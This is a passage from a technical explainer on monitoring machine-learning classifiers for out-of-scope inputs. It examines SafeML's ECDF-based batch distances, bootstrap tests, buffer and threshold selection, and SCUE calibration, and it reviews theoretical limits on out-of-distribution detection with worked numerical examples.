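The size of the classifier also matters, because the same added computing time slows a fast network by a larger proportion. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) found that nearest neighbours took between 1.04 and 1.26 times as long as energy, with the larger differences on smaller models. Ensembles are harder to speed up. Five networks that each take 7 milliseconds need 35 milliseconds if they run one after another, slightly more than the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera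 recording 30 a second.

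## How SafeML compares a batch of inputs with the training data

SafeML works on batches of inputs, unlike the detectors described so far. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed monitoring a classifier by measuring the statistical distance between its training data and the data it receives in use. The method needs no correct labels during operation, and it works with any kind of classifier because it compares data rather than models. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 on uncertainty in machine learning cites the method. The project's documentation still describes SafeML as experimental research software.

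### From training data to a decision

SafeML needs a trusted dataset to compare with. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, extended the method to images under the name SafeML II. They assume that this dataset covers most situations, has correct labels and is fairly balanced between classes. The procedure then has an offline part (steps 1 and 2) and an online part:

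1. Train the classifier and check that it is accurate enough. SafeML II suggests more than 95%, for example.
2. For each class and each feature, store the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of the training values. At each value x, the ECDF gives the share of data points at or below x. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a particular pixel.
3. During operation, collect inputs in a buffer until there are enough to compare.
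4. Classify the inputs and group them by predicted class, since nobody knows the correct classes yet.
5. For each group and feature, compute the ECDF and its distance from the stored one.
6. If the distances are small, accept the classifier's outputs and store a report. If they are slightly too large, collect more data. If they are far too large, ask a person to take over.

(SafeML II expresses the last step as a confidence that must exceed a threshold. One passage has the system accept an output when the *distance* exceeds the threshold, which must be a slip.)

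The comparison can involve many distributions. SafeML II shrinks each traffic sign picture to 30 by 30 pixels and treats the red, green and blue values as separate features, which gives 2,700 features per picture. It stores one ECDF per feature for each of the 43 classes in GTSRB, or 116,100 in total.

A batch that happens to contain many stop signs contains a lot of red, so comparing it with all the training pictures at once would produce a large distance even though nothing is wrong. Grouping by predicted class avoids this by comparing stop signs only with stop signs, but it also discards the class proportions. On the motorway under repair, with its many roadworks signs, each group would look much like its training class, and all the distances could stay small. A batch monitor can detect such a label shift only if it compares the whole batch or counts the predicted classes.

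The groups also depend on the classifier that SafeML is meant to check. A sign of an unknown class goes in the group for whichever class the classifier assigned it. Unknown signs may change a group's distribution a lot if the classifier assigns them all to that class, but they change each group only a little if it spreads them over many classes.

Finally, grouping splits the buffer by class, so a buffer of 120 signs spread over 43 classes has fewer than three signs per class on average, which is too few to estimate a distribution. The system would have to wait until each class has enough inputs, which could take weeks for a rare sign. *Keep your Distance*, a later paper on choosing SafeML's settings, avoids the problem by comparing the whole buffer with a random sample of the training data. That version can detect changes in class proportions, but it can also raise an alarm because a car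 has been driving along a street with an unusual mix of signs.

### Five distances between two samples

Let F be the ECDF of a feature in the training data, G its ECDF in the buffer, and H the ECDF of both samples pooled. SafeML offers several distances between F and G, which statisticians developed as tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) gives formulas for four of them, in which z runs over all the pooled data points:

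- Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS): max |F(z) − G(z)|
- Kuiper: max (F(z) − G(z)) − min (F(z) − G(z))
- Cramér-von Mises: Σ (F(z) − G(z))²
- Anderson-Darling: Σ (F(z) − G(z))² / [H(z)(1 − H(z))]

The fifth, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between the two curves, ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

Suppose a feature has the training values {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the buffer contains {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. At x = 2, F is 0.4 and G is 0. The gap stays at 0.4 until x = 6, where it shrinks to 0.2, and it closes at x = 7, so KS is 0.4. G is never above F, so the minimum of F − G is 0, and Kuiper is also 0.4. The area between the curves is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2, which equals the shift in each value.

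Suppose the buffer contains {1, 1, 3, 5, 5}. The mean is still 3, but the values are more spread out. G is 0.2 above F between 1 and 2, and 0.2 below it between 4 and 5. KS takes the largest gap in either direction, which is 0.2. Kuiper adds the two gaps and gives 0.4, the same as for the first buffer.

| Distance from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5, 6, 7} | {1, 1, 3, 5, 5} |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 |
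| Kuiper | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| Anderson-Darling | 6.56 | 0.76 |
| Wasserstein | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Kuiper is therefore the better choice when the spread may change but the mean may not, as Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues also point out. KS is easy to interpret, but because it uses only the largest gap, it doesn't measure how long the gap persists. The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the gaps at all data points. The textbook chapter *Comparison of two distributions* rates KS as the simplest and most versatile test but less powerful than Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling, meaning it more often misses a real difference.

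Chance differences between two ECDFs are larger in the middle of the data than at the ends, and Anderson-Darling corrects for this. *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) describes this problem as the motivation for the test. Anderson-Darling divides the squared gap between the ECDFs by H(1 − H), so a gap of 0.2 contributes 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 in the middle, where H = 0.5, but 0.04/0.09 = 0.44 where H = 0.1. This makes the distance more sensitive to changes among very low and very high values, such as a few unusually dark pictures.

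Unlike the other four distances, the Wasserstein distance uses the actual values and not only their order. If the first buffer were {3, 4, 5, 60, 70}, the other four distances would not change, because the ten pooled values would still be in the same order. The Wasserstein distance would rise from 2 to 25.4. R Documentation's *two_sample* describes this use of the values as an advantage of Wasserstein and of DTS, Dowd's weighted version of it. The drawback is that a Wasserstein distance has units, so an average over several features mostly reflects those with the largest numbers unless developers first bring all features to a common scale.

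Changing the number of inputs also affects the distances differently. If every value in the first example occurred ten times, KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein would stay the same, but the two sums would be ten times as large. Some programs divide by the sample size to prevent this, so a threshold for one version of a distance can be useless for another.

### Why a larger distance should mean more errors

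A distance is useful for safety only if it is related to the classifier's errors. Aslansefat and colleagues try to derive this relationship from a classical result about how well two classes can be told apart.

Consider a single feature x and two classes. For each x, the best possible classifier chooses the more probable class, so its chance of error is the probability of the other class, min[P(1|x), P(2|x)]. The smaller of two non-negative numbers a and b is at most a^λ b^(1−λ) for any λ between 0 and 1. Applying this inequality at every x and averaging gives the Chernoff bound:

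P(error) ≤ P(1)^λ P(2)^(1−λ) ∫ p(x|1)^λ p(x|2)^(1−λ) dx.

Suppose both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. With λ = 1/2, the bound becomes ½ exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between the means. As d grows, both the bound and the best classifier's actual error rate fall. For d = 2, the bound is 0.30 and the error rate is 0.16. For d = 4, they are 0.07 and 0.02.

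SafeML then applies the formula to one class in the training data and the same class in the field data, instead of to two different classes. The error bound is now highest when the field data match the training data perfectly, which is the opposite of what a monitor needs. Aslansefat and colleagues notice this. They write that comparing a class with itself should ideally give an error probability of one, and they reinterpret the formula as a measure of similarity. That may be a reasonable way to build a similarity score, but the bound then gives no information about the classifier's errors.

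The next step has a similar problem. For two equally common classes separated at a threshold T, with class 2 mostly below T, equation 13 of the paper gives

P(error) = 1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distribution functions of the two classes. Here the error falls as the distance grows. (The equation omits a factor of ½ for the class probabilities, which doesn't affect the direction.) Equation 14 then introduces the KS distance as an approximation of the error:

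P(error) ≈ sup_x (F₂(x) − F₁(x)).

In equation 14, the error rises as the distance grows. In the example with means 2 apart, the largest difference between the two functions is 0.68. Equation 13 gives an error of 0.32, or the correct 0.16 once the missing factor is restored, while equation 14 gives 0.68. No argument connects the two equations, because equation 13 is about telling two classes apart and equation 14 is about a class that has changed since training.

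The claim that a classifier makes more errors as the field data move away from the training data is therefore an empirical hypothesis. It is plausible, and Aslansefat and colleagues test it by comparing distances with measured accuracy. They also acknowledge that some models are robust to some shift, which weakens the link between distance and errors. The sign classifiers trained without German pictures are an example.

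If the correct class for each input has not changed, the error rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The KS distance for one feature covers only sets of the form "this feature is at most x", so it can be much smaller than the total variation distance. A large KS distance therefore shows that the error rate could have risen a lot, but this is also possible when the KS distance is small.

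### What feature-by-feature distances miss

SafeML's distances work on one feature at a time. The project's *Python API reference* specifies two one-dimensional samples as the input to each ECDF distance. To get a single value for a batch, developers usually average the distances over all features, which can hide a large change in one feature. If one of 11 features has a KS distance of 0.6 and the others have 0.1, the average is only about 0.15.

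A more basic problem is that all these distances can stay at zero when the way features depend on each other changes. Suppose a class has two features, and its training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the field, the classifier assigns the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) to this class. Each feature takes the values 0 and 1 in both samples, so all five distances are zero for both features, although no field point matches a training point. One of the synthetic datasets in the original SafeML paper has two classes that differ in this way, which is called the XOR pattern.

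The same can happen with pictures. If someone takes 120 pictures of stop signs and shuffles the values at each pixel position separately between the pictures, every picture turns into a speckled mixture of many others. The set of values at each position stays the same, so the pixel-by-pixel distances between the original batch and the shuffled one are all zero.

Comparing the features jointly would solve this in principle, but it takes far more data. Ramdas, Trillos and Cuturi (2015) explain in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that ECDF tests are popular in one dimension but less common in several, mostly because a joint ECDF is hard to estimate. Dividing each of 11 features into ten intervals gives 100 billion combinations, and a buffer of 120 inputs leaves nearly all of them empty. For data with many features, statisticians more often use tests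 based on kernels (similarity functions like the one in the one-class SVM) or on distances between whole data points.

### Significance and size

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical ECDFs, so even an in-scope batch almost always has a distance above zero. For continuous data, the KS distance between two samples of five values from the same distribution is at least 0.4 in 87% of cases. The 0.4 in the first worked example would therefore be no reason for an alarm.

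For larger samples, the 5% limit for KS, the value that chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time, is approximately

1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)),

where n is the number of inputs in the buffer and m the number in the training data. If m is very large, this is close to 1.36/√n. The limit is about 0.124 for a buffer of 120 inputs and 0.043 for 1,000.

Suppose a small but real change shifts a feature's distribution by a KS distance of 0.06. The monitor would usually not find the change significant with 120 inputs but usually would with 1,000, even though the change and any effect it has on the classifier are the same. A p-value indicates how surprising a distance would be if nothing had changed. Almost any difference becomes significant with a large enough buffer, including a slight change in camera settings that has no effect on accuracy, while a dangerous change may not reach significance with a small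 one. Developers therefore have to decide separately how large a distance they are willing to accept.

We can also use the limit to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs it takes to trigger an alarm. If a share s of the buffer comes from elsewhere and the rest matches the training data, the KS distance is at most s, apart from chance variation. In a buffer of 120, roughly 15 inputs would have to be out of scope to exceed the limit of 0.124, and more if their values overlap with normal ones. A single Chinese sign among 500 German ones can change the KS distance by at most 0.002, well below the 5% limit of 0.061. The Wasserstein distance has no such cap, so one extreme value can dominate it, but it is also more sensitive to harmless outliers.

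All of these limits assume that the inputs in the buffer are independent, but successive camera frames are not. If a car films the same sign in 30 frames, the frames will have nearly the same lighting, angle and background. A buffer of 120 frames may then hold little more information than four separate pictures. The correct limit would be much higher than 0.124, and a monitor that uses the standard formula would raise many false alarms.

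### Bootstrap p-values in SafeML II

The original SafeML compared distances directly with a threshold. SafeML II first checks whether each distance could be due to chance. It computes a p-value with 1,000 rounds of bootstrapping, keeps distances with p below 0.05 and drops the rest. R Documentation describes a common way to do such a test:

1. Compute the distance between the training sample and the buffer.
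2. Combine the two samples and draw two new random samples of the original sizes from the combined data.
3. Compute the distance between these new samples, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of the resampled distances that are at least as large as the original one.

If 12 of 1,000 resampled distances are at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012. The procedure doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the distance, so it works for both the Wasserstein and Kuiper distances.

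For pictures, the filter is meant to remove noise from pixels whose values vary for reasons unrelated to the sign, such as the background. But because it tests each of the 2,700 features in a picture separately, about 135 will have p below 0.05 even when nothing has changed, often in clumps because neighbouring pixels are similar. The filter can also discard real changes. The SafeML II experiment used a buffer of 15 pictures, for which the KS distance must exceed about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, so the filter would usually drop a pixel whose distribution had shifted by 0.2, as if it had not changed.

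Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, go further and apply the test to single pictures. They treat the pixel values of one picture as a sample and compute its Wasserstein distance from the training pictures of the predicted class, separately for red, green and blue. According to their formula, the monitor flags the picture if the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. (One sentence in the paper requires all three colours to differ significantly, but the next one agrees with the formula.)

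Using the pixels of one picture as the batch removes the wait for a buffer to fill, but it turns SafeML into a single-input detector and makes the p-value hard to interpret. The pixels of one picture share the same lighting, whereas the training pixels come from many pictures taken in different light. An ordinary dusk picture can therefore get a very small p-value when compared with the pooled training pixels, even if the training data contain many dusk pictures. To get a meaningful false alarm rate, developers would have to compare the picture's distance from the training pixels with the distances measured for other whole pictures of the same class.

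### Choosing the buffer size and the threshold

SafeML and SafeML II rely on experts to choose the buffer size and the thresholds. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure for choosing both.

Farhad and colleagues choose the buffer size using power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a chosen probability. They measure the difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. In a standard t-test at the 5% level, detecting d = 0.5 with a probability of 80% takes about 64 samples per group, and detecting d = 0.2 takes about 394. For simulated driving data, the largest number they obtained was 91. They multiplied it by 1.3 as a margin and rounded to 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

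This calculation only covers differences in means. In the second worked example, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 1, 3, 5, 5} both have a mean of 3, so d is 0 and no buffer would be large enough for a t-test to detect the change, yet the Kuiper distance is the same as for the shift by 2. A buffer size from this analysis may be too small for detecting changes in spread or shape, and the problem is worse when frames depend on each other.

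To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues start with the distance between misclassified test inputs and a random sample of the training data, then raise it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. At each step they record how often the monitor flags batches that the classifier got entirely wrong, and how often it flags batches that the classifier got at least 80% right. Developers choose the step with an acceptable balance between the two. This procedure measures the link between distance and error empirically for the application at hand. However, the threshold is based on errors seen in development, and errors caused by an unforeseen change may occur at quite different distances.

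In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replace the t-test with a bootstrapped power analysis. They repeatedly draw batches of correctly and incorrectly classified inputs and compute each batch's distance from the training data. A trial passes if the distances for the correct batches are below the test's critical value and those for the incorrect batches are above it. The share of trials that pass estimates the power at that buffer size, and developers increase the size until the share is high enough. For the driving data, this gave 140 inputs rather than 120. The bootstrapped analysis uses the same distance as the monitor, so it can respond to differences other than those in the mean.

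The project's *Frequently asked questions* still recommend choosing the threshold for each application by counting false alarms and missed shifts in representative scenarios. They also recommend checking the buffer size against the data rate and the acceptable delay. A car that passes 200 signs an hour, for example, would take 36 minutes to fill a buffer with 120 separate signs.

### Network features in place of pixels

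Like a one-class SVM on raw pixels, SafeML II is sensitive to small shifts in a sign's position. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest using a middle layer of the network instead.

Farhad and colleagues do something similar in both of their papers with features from the classifier's last layers. In the 2023 paper, they use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the layer's 100 features. PCA replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations, sorted by how much of the variation in the data each one accounts for. The first 11 combinations accounted for at least 85% of the variation, so the monitor had to compare only 11 distributions.

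PCA can also reveal some changes in dependence between features that are missed when each feature is tested separately. In the example with training points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first component is proportional to the sum of the two features. The training points have sums of 0 and 2, while the field points (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have a sum of 1, so KS rises from 0 to 0.5. Other changes in dependence can still go undetected, since the monitor tests only the components it keeps, and tests each of them separately. These components are the directions in which the *training* data vary most, and an unfamiliar input may differ mainly in one of the discarded directions.

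This version of the monitor depends on the classifier. Farhad and colleagues correctly say that they use the network only to extract features, but a company that receives only the classifier's predicted labels doesn't have those features, so it could run the original SafeML but not this version. Like other feature-based detectors, the monitor also cannot distinguish between signs that the network maps to the same features. Dunn and colleagues' variant for quantum classifiers differs even more from the original, because it compares the model's correct outputs with its incorrect ones instead of comparing field data with training data.

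### The Epps-Singleton test

Bootstrapping a p-value for every feature takes time, because the system has to recompute each distance hundreds of times. As a faster alternative, Farhad and colleagues added the Epps-Singleton test, which compares empirical characteristic functions rather than ECDFs. For a sample x₁, ..., x_n, this function is

φ(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(i t xⱼ),

where i is the imaginary unit. Its real part is the average of cos(t xⱼ) and its imaginary part the average of sin(t xⱼ). The test evaluates the function at t = 0.4 and t = 0.8, so it summarizes each sample in four averages. It then combines the differences between the two samples' averages into one number, taking into account how much each average varies by chance. For large samples from the same distribution, this number follows a known chi-squared distribution, from which the p-value can be read off without resampling.

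The Epps-Singleton test is fast because it uses only four averages, but it can miss a difference between two distributions that agree on all four. Such exact agreement is probably rare in practice. KS would detect any difference in a single feature's distribution if the buffer were large enough. Like KS, the Epps-Singleton test handles one feature at a time, so it doesn't detect changes in how features depend on each other.

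### From a distance to a value between 0 and 1

A threshold gives only a yes-or-no answer, but a safety system may need to respond differently to slight and severe shifts, or be stricter near a school. The Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE), from the 2023 paper of the same name, converts a distance into a value between 0 and 1.

Developers first build a calibration set of batches on which the classifier's accuracy varies. They can get inputs that it classifies badly by corrupting pictures, for instance with fog or frost, or by leaving a class out of training. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a version for traffic signs with 1,500 batches of 50 pictures. Half of the pictures stay unchanged, and each of the others gets blur, fog or both.

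For each batch, the developers compute the distance from the training data and the share of wrong classifications. They then fit a curve to these pairs. Farhad and colleagues found a second-degree polynomial sufficient for the ECDF distances and chose a logarithmic curve for Epps-Singleton. During operation, the monitor computes a distance x and looks up its uncertainty:

- 0 if x is below the smallest distance in the calibration set,
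- 1 if x is above the largest,
- the value of the fitted curve otherwise.

Equation 3 of the paper has a misprint in its first case, which is given as x > Min. Read literally, this case would give an uncertainty of 0 to every distance between the smallest and the largest, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.

Suppose the calibration distances range from 0.05 to 0.40 and the fitted curve is 5x². A distance of 0.2 then gives an uncertainty of 0.20, and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.45. At 0.39 the uncertainty is 0.76, and just above 0.40 it jumps to 1. It is set to 1 as a precaution because the calibration set contains no batches at such distances, although a harmless change could also produce a large distance. Farhad and colleagues also require the uncertainty to rise with distance. A second-degree polynomial doesn't always do this, so developers should check that the curve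 doesn't turn downwards within the calibrated range.

The paper is less clear about what SCUE measures. Its text describes the calibration batches as mixtures of inputs inside and outside the operational design domain, but its algorithm draws them from correctly and incorrectly classified inputs and records the share of correct ones. A SCUE of 0.3 therefore means that the classifier is estimated to get 30% of the batch wrong, not that there is a 30% probability that the car has left its scope. Some of those errors may come from imperfect model fit or poor input quality, which Kläs counts separately from scope uncertainty. Using SCUE as the scope component in his scheme could therefore count these errors twice.

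SCUE replaces the failed derivation from the Chernoff bound with a measured relationship between distance and error. The project's *Python quick start* warns that a raw distance is not a calibrated probability of failure, and SCUE is an attempt to calibrate it. But the calibration applies to the corruptions and class mix the developers chose. For example, fog and a new kind of sign might both produce a distance of 0.2. SCUE would then assign the same uncertainty to both, even if the classifier read most of the foggy signs correctly and none of the new ones.

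## What theory shows about detecting the unfamiliar without examples of it

Developers of a monitor have samples from inside the scope but none that represent everything outside it. They can therefore estimate the false alarm rate, which depends only on the in-scope distribution P, but not the detection rate, which depends on the unknown distribution Q of out-of-scope inputs.

Developers can collect some out-of-scope pictures and count how many the detector flags, but the result holds only for that kind of picture. One detector described earlier caught most house numbers but few places, and its detection rate on a third kind of picture could still be anything. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that no test can represent the inputs outside a classifier's scope, because there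 are infinitely many of them. They therefore assume that the classifier always fails on those inputs.

Any guarantee about detection therefore needs an assumption about Q. The theoretical results differ mainly in which assumptions they make.

### Every score misses some distributions

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat detection as a hypothesis test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x comes from the in-scope distribution P, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. They prove that for any score, even one that uses perfect knowledge of P, there is a Q on which the detector does no better than guessing. The proof assumes only that different in-scope inputs can share a score, which is almost always true because a score reduces thousands of pixel values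 to one number.

The proof constructs such a Q by keeping the distribution of scores the same as under P, but making some inputs with a given score rarer than they are under P and others with that score more common. Q therefore differs from P, but at every threshold the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In one of their examples, P has two independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. The score is −log p(x), which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Q uses the same points but flips the sign of the second feature whenever the two features have opposite signs, so all of its points lie in two of the four quadrants. The flips don't change any point's distance from the origin, so the score can't distinguish Q from P even when the density model is exact.

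However, this Q produces only inputs that P could also have produced, as on the motorway under repair, where only the proportions of signs have changed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also point out that if P and Q do not overlap, the exact density of P separates them perfectly. Their theorem rules out a universal detector, but not one for unknown sign classes.

If P and Q overlap, no single-input detector can be perfect. Its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. On the motorway, the share of roadworks signs rises from 5% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.25. A detector that flags every roadworks sign reaches this limit, since its detection rate is 30% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

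### What a batch test can detect

Testing a batch of signs can work much better on the motorway. Among 120 independently drawn signs, about 6 would normally be roadworks signs, compared with about 36 on the motorway. An alarm that goes off at 19 or more roadworks signs would almost never sound falsely or miss the change.

A test's power, its probability of detecting a real change, increases with sample size. Suppose the mean of one feature shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate compares the buffer's mean with that of a very large training set. The test detects the shift 19% of the time with 30 inputs, 59% with 120 and 99% with 480. Chance variation in the buffer's mean shrinks with the square root of the buffer size, so detecting a shift half as large equally reliably takes four times as many inputs.

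Extra features can increase a test's power if they also shift, because they add evidence, but unchanged features reduce it by adding only chance variation. Suppose the features are independent and a test sums the squared differences in their means. If one feature shifts by 0.2, adding 99 unchanged features reduces the power with 120 inputs from 59% to about 10%. Adding 2,699 unchanged features, which brings the total to the number of pixel values in SafeML II, reduces it to about 6%, barely above the false alarm rate.

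The best test depends on how the change is spread over the features. The table compares a test based on the sum of squared differences with one that raises an alarm if any single difference is large. Both tests use 120 inputs with 100 independent features each, and both have a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Change in the means | Power of the sum | Power of the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
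| One feature shifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 61% | 98% |
| All 100 features shift by 0.1 standard deviations | almost 100% | 58% |

Neither test is designed to detect changes that leave the means unchanged, such as the Q with flipped signs. Each feature on its own still has a standard normal distribution, so SafeML's feature-by-feature distances would miss the change however large the buffer. A test that counts how often the two features have the same sign would need only ten inputs, because all ten always have matching signs under Q, while under P this happens in only one batch in 1,024. But that test could not detect a change that doubled both features.

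If Q is fully specified, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the most powerful test for one input at any given false alarm rate. The test flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. A different Q usually gives a different ratio, so a test that is optimal for fog will generally not be optimal for new signs. Some batch tests can detect any fixed change if the buffer is large enough, but no single buffer size is enough for all changes, because a change can be arbitrarily small.

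### Low density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density depends on how the data are represented. They therefore object to defining "unusual" as low density under P, though this definition seems natural when Q is not specified.

Suppose x is the brightness of a pixel, between 0 and 1, with density p(x) = 2x. A dark pixel with x = 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has density 1.8, so a density detector ranks the dark pixel as more unusual. Now suppose the camera stores z = x³ instead. No information is lost, because the cube root of z gives x back. But the change stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, and the density changes accordingly:

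p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx| = 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x).

The dark pixel now has density 6.7 and the bright one 0.74, so the detector ranks the bright pixel as more unusual. If the camera stored z = x², the density would be 1 everywhere, and the detector couldn't rank the pixels.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works in general. For any density p(x) that is positive on a convex region, and any continuous target score s(x) that stays above some positive number, an invertible, continuous change of coordinates makes the density at each point equal s(x). The proof changes only one coordinate, replacing it with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. The proof makes the distribution uniform, swaps the two points by a local rotation,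 and then reverses the first step. Training a network to produce features with, say, a Gaussian distribution is therefore not enough to make low density a reliable sign of an anomaly.

The argument assumes that an invertible change of format should not affect which inputs count as anomalies. According to appliedAI TransferLab, ICLR reviewers rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Their position is defensible, since choosing a good representation is a large part of building a detector. But if the representation matters this much, developers need a reason for their choice, and the fact that a camera outputs pixel values is a weak reason for using them.

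Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object that a change of coordinates cannot give positive density to an input that P never produces, so such inputs always stay at the bottom of the ranking. They think it is reasonable to assume that the distributions of animal photographs and house-number photographs do not overlap, meaning that neither produces the other's images, though they admit that nobody can test this assumption. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the pictures would give every possible picture a positive density.

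Even without overlap, density detectors can fail because their model of P is slightly wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give an example in which P is uniform over a million inputs and Q covers 100 others. A model that wrongly assigns just over 0.01% of the probability to Q's inputs, spread evenly, will rank all of them as more normal than any of P's. It would generate an input from Q only about once in 10,000 samples, and its likelihood on normal test data would be almost as high as a perfect model's. This could explain why deep generative models often give images of house numbers a higher density than the images of animals and vehicles they were trained on.

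Both papers recommend stating an explicit assumption, q, about how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. The density ratio p(x)/q(x) doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them divides both densities by the same factor. If q is uniform in the brightness example, the ratio is 2x whether the camera stores x or x³. Scoring inputs by low density alone is equivalent to using this ratio with a q that is uniform in whatever coordinates the developers happened to use. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a fix for bad density models.

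### When normal examples are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect out-of-scope inputs from in-scope training data alone. They consider a collection of possible pairs of P and Q. Detection is learnable for that collection if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair. If a share α of inputs is out of scope, the risk of a rule h is

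R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in and R_out are its average losses on in-scope and out-of-scope inputs.

Learning requires the linear condition, which is that the lowest possible R must equal (1 − α) times the lowest possible R_in plus α times the lowest possible R_out. The training data contain no information about α, so the algorithm has to choose one rule that is close to optimal whether out-of-scope inputs are rare or common. That rule must therefore be good on both kinds of input at once.

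Overlap generally violates the condition. Suppose a region of inputs has a probability of 10% under both P and Q. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and flagging everything makes R_out zero, so the condition requires a combined risk of zero. But any rule makes errors in the shared region, and for α = 0.5 its risk is at least 0.05. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable for the collection of all pairs, unless the available rules all agree on which inputs are in scope.

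The same paper also proves that, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, no learning method can succeed for every such pair of distributions when the set of available rules has a finite VC dimension, some rule accepts infinitely many inputs, and every input is flagged by at least one rule. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible. Neural networks typically have one, so the theorem applies to them.

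Networks can learn detection over all non-overlapping pairs exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition. A detector could memorize the training pictures and flag everything else, and its false alarm rate would eventually approach zero. But this guarantee has no practical value, because there are about 10^6502 possible colour pictures of 30 by 30 pixels.

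Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They show that detection can remain unlearnable even when there is no overlap, any rule is allowed, and the amount of data needed may differ from one distribution to another.

For example, suppose in-scope inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every out-of-scope input equals one fixed number in that interval, which an in-scope input has probability zero of equaling. The training data contain no information about which number it is. A rule that accepts a fraction *a* of the interval has a false alarm rate of 1 − *a* and, averaged over the possible numbers, misses the out-of-scope input with probability *a*. The two error rates add up to 1, as they would for guessing, no matter how much training data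 the developers collect.

The same paper also shows which further assumptions make detection learnable. In the table, a fixed sample size means that, for a given accuracy, the same number of training examples is enough for every distribution.

| Assumption besides no overlap | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution | Learnable with a fixed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
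| Known minimum distance between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs | Yes | If the in-scope region has a known maximum diameter |
| Known limit on how abruptly the density of P or Q can change | Yes | If the in-scope region has a known maximum diameter |
| Convex in-scope region, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex in-scope region and P has a density, two or more dimensions | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance τ between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs is known, the learner can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never misses an out-of-scope input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the in-scope region. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and the threshold set to τ. In practice, developers don't know τ and choose the threshold from the false alarm rate, which doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch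 every out-of-scope input.

The amount of data needed can also be impractically large. For one feature between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, dividing the interval into ten cells shows that 74 examples are enough to keep the expected false alarm rate at or below 5%. For 11 such features, cells with sides of 0.1 require a τ of about 0.33, and the same calculation gives roughly 740 billion examples. This is an upper bound for the worst distribution, and far fewer may be enough for real data. Reducing a picture to a few network features would help, but in-scope and out-of-scope inputs may then no longer be a distance τ apart.

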